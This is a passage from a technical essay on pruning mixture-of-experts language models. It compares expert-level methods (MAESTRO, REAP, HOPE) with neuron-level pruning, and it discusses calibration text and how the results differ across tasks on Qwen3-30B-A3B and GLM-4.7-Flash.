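| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 91.8 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 78.8 | 90.3 | 93.4 |

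These results don't show that the routes matter, because the route information cancels out of the score. Suppose expert $i$ processes $n_i$ tokens, and $C_{ij}$ of them go on to expert $j$ in the next layer. Each token uses $k$ experts there, so the counts from expert $i$ add up to $k n_i$, and the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is $C_{ij}/(k n_i)$. If the chain's time at each expert is proportional to $n_i$, the amount arriving at expert $j$ is

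$$\sum_i n_i\,\frac{C_{ij}}{k n_i} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i C_{ij} = n_j.$$

The usage counts therefore reproduce themselves from layer to layer, which makes them the chain's long-run distribution. Apart from small effects where one token's last layer leads to the next token's first, MAESTRO ranks experts by usage frequency on text the model generates, so its results are more relevant to frequency than to interactions. Frequency did better than REAP in all four comparisons, perhaps because of the text used for counting. When Goel and colleagues counted in a single pass over existing text, GPT-OSS-20B kept 97.8% instead of 98.9%.

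The additional training also hides much of the damage, as fine-tuning did in Mixtral. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B kept only 78.5% of its original performance after MAESTRO removed a quarter of its experts, and 77.9% after REAP removed the same share.

Even if a score preserved the routes, it would not show that an early expert matters just because it leads to an important later one. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but does not survive because of the boulder. Similarly, an early expert may change which expert runs later, and so make that later expert necessary, without improving the final prediction.

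Treating effects as additive is often good enough for small cuts. HOPE and REAP were nearly equal with a quarter of the experts removed, as one-shot and gradual dropping were in Mixtral. For larger cuts, engineers can drop experts gradually. None of these methods directly measures whether effects add up, but doing so is simple for a sample of pairs. Researchers would remove each expert alone and then both together, and calculate

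$$C(\{i,j\}) - C(\{i\}) - C(\{j\}).$$

The result is zero if the effects are additive and 1 for the duplicates. It would be negative if removing the second expert did less harm once the first was gone.

### Parts of experts

An expert consists of hundreds or thousands of internal units, often called neurons, and removing the expert removes all of them. Suppose half of an expert's neurons lower the loss by 0.2 nats and the other half raise it by 0.2. Removing the whole expert would then leave the loss unchanged, although removing either half would change it.

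*Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* finds that an expert's information is concentrated in a few of its channels, and argues that pruning whole experts is too coarse. Qwen3's super experts are an extreme case, because each relies heavily on a single parameter.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, score individual neurons in six models. For neuron $i$ of an expert with gate weight $g$, the score is

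$$I_i = \lVert w_i\rVert\Bigl(\sum_t \bigl[g(u_t)\,a_i(u_t)\bigr]^2\Bigr)^{1/2},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $w_i$ is the vector that it adds to the expert's output. The sum covers all tokens in a sample, so a neuron scores higher if the router selects its expert often.

Zhou and colleagues selected the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that scored highest for each kind of text, such as code, medicine or Chinese. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Neurons important for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, and the router tended to favour those experts for that text. The median correlation between this concentration and the router's preference was 0.37–0.67 across the six models, but fell to 0.16–0.38 when they corrected the scores for how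 often each expert was used. Usage therefore explains part of the relationship, but the neurons an expert contains matter even among experts used equally often.

Zhou and colleagues then deleted the lowest-scoring neurons across all the experts in a layer. With a quarter of the neurons deleted, the models kept 91–98% of their performance. With half deleted, four of the six models kept 83–88%, but Qwen3-30B-A3B kept only 61%.

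The loss behind that average is very uneven. The table gives the percentage of the intact model's performance that remained after pruning neurons or, with REAP, pruning the same share of whole experts. The figures marked "about" for Qwen3 and for REAP on GLM are calculated from the reported ones.

| Model and method | Question answering | Generation | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B**, half kept | | | |
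| REAP | 67.3 | about 85 | 76.7 |
| Neurons, 11 kinds of calibration text | about 91 | 35.6 | 61.0 |
| Neurons, five generation sets only | 80.0 | 61.6 | 70.1 |
| **GLM-4.7-Flash**, three-quarters kept | | | |
| REAP | 86.2 | about 104 | 95.7 |
| Neurons, 11 kinds of calibration text | about 95 | about 95 | 95.6 |

In Qwen3, removing neurons preserved most of the model's ability to answer questions but left it able to solve only 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. REAP reduced performance more on question answering than on generation. A researcher who tested only one kind of task would draw the wrong conclusion about which method had removed the less important parts. In Command A+, too, how important a group of experts appeared depended on the measure.

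The choice of calibration text explains much of the loss on generation. When Zhou and colleagues calibrated on only their five generation sets, the HumanEval score rose from 0.6% to 63.4%, with the same scoring method and the same number of neurons. They compared their method with published REAP models, which had their own calibration text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing neurons instead of experts. It also mattered how they combined the scores for different kinds of text. Giving priority to each neuron's highest relative score, instead of adding the scores, lowered Qwen3's overall result from 61.0% to 44.5%.

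Whole experts are still worth studying because the router chooses between them, and deleting them reduces memory without changing the shape of those that remain. The Qwen3 results also show that pruning smaller units isn't necessarily better. But they don't show whether a whole expert was needed or only some of its neurons. To find out, researchers could compare deleting an expert's low-scoring neurons with deleting the same number of its neurons at random in a separate run. Zhou and colleagues used a similar baseline for the overlap between samples, fixing how many neurons came from each expert, and the real overlap exceeded it by 22–40 percentage points. Their pruning results have no such baseline.
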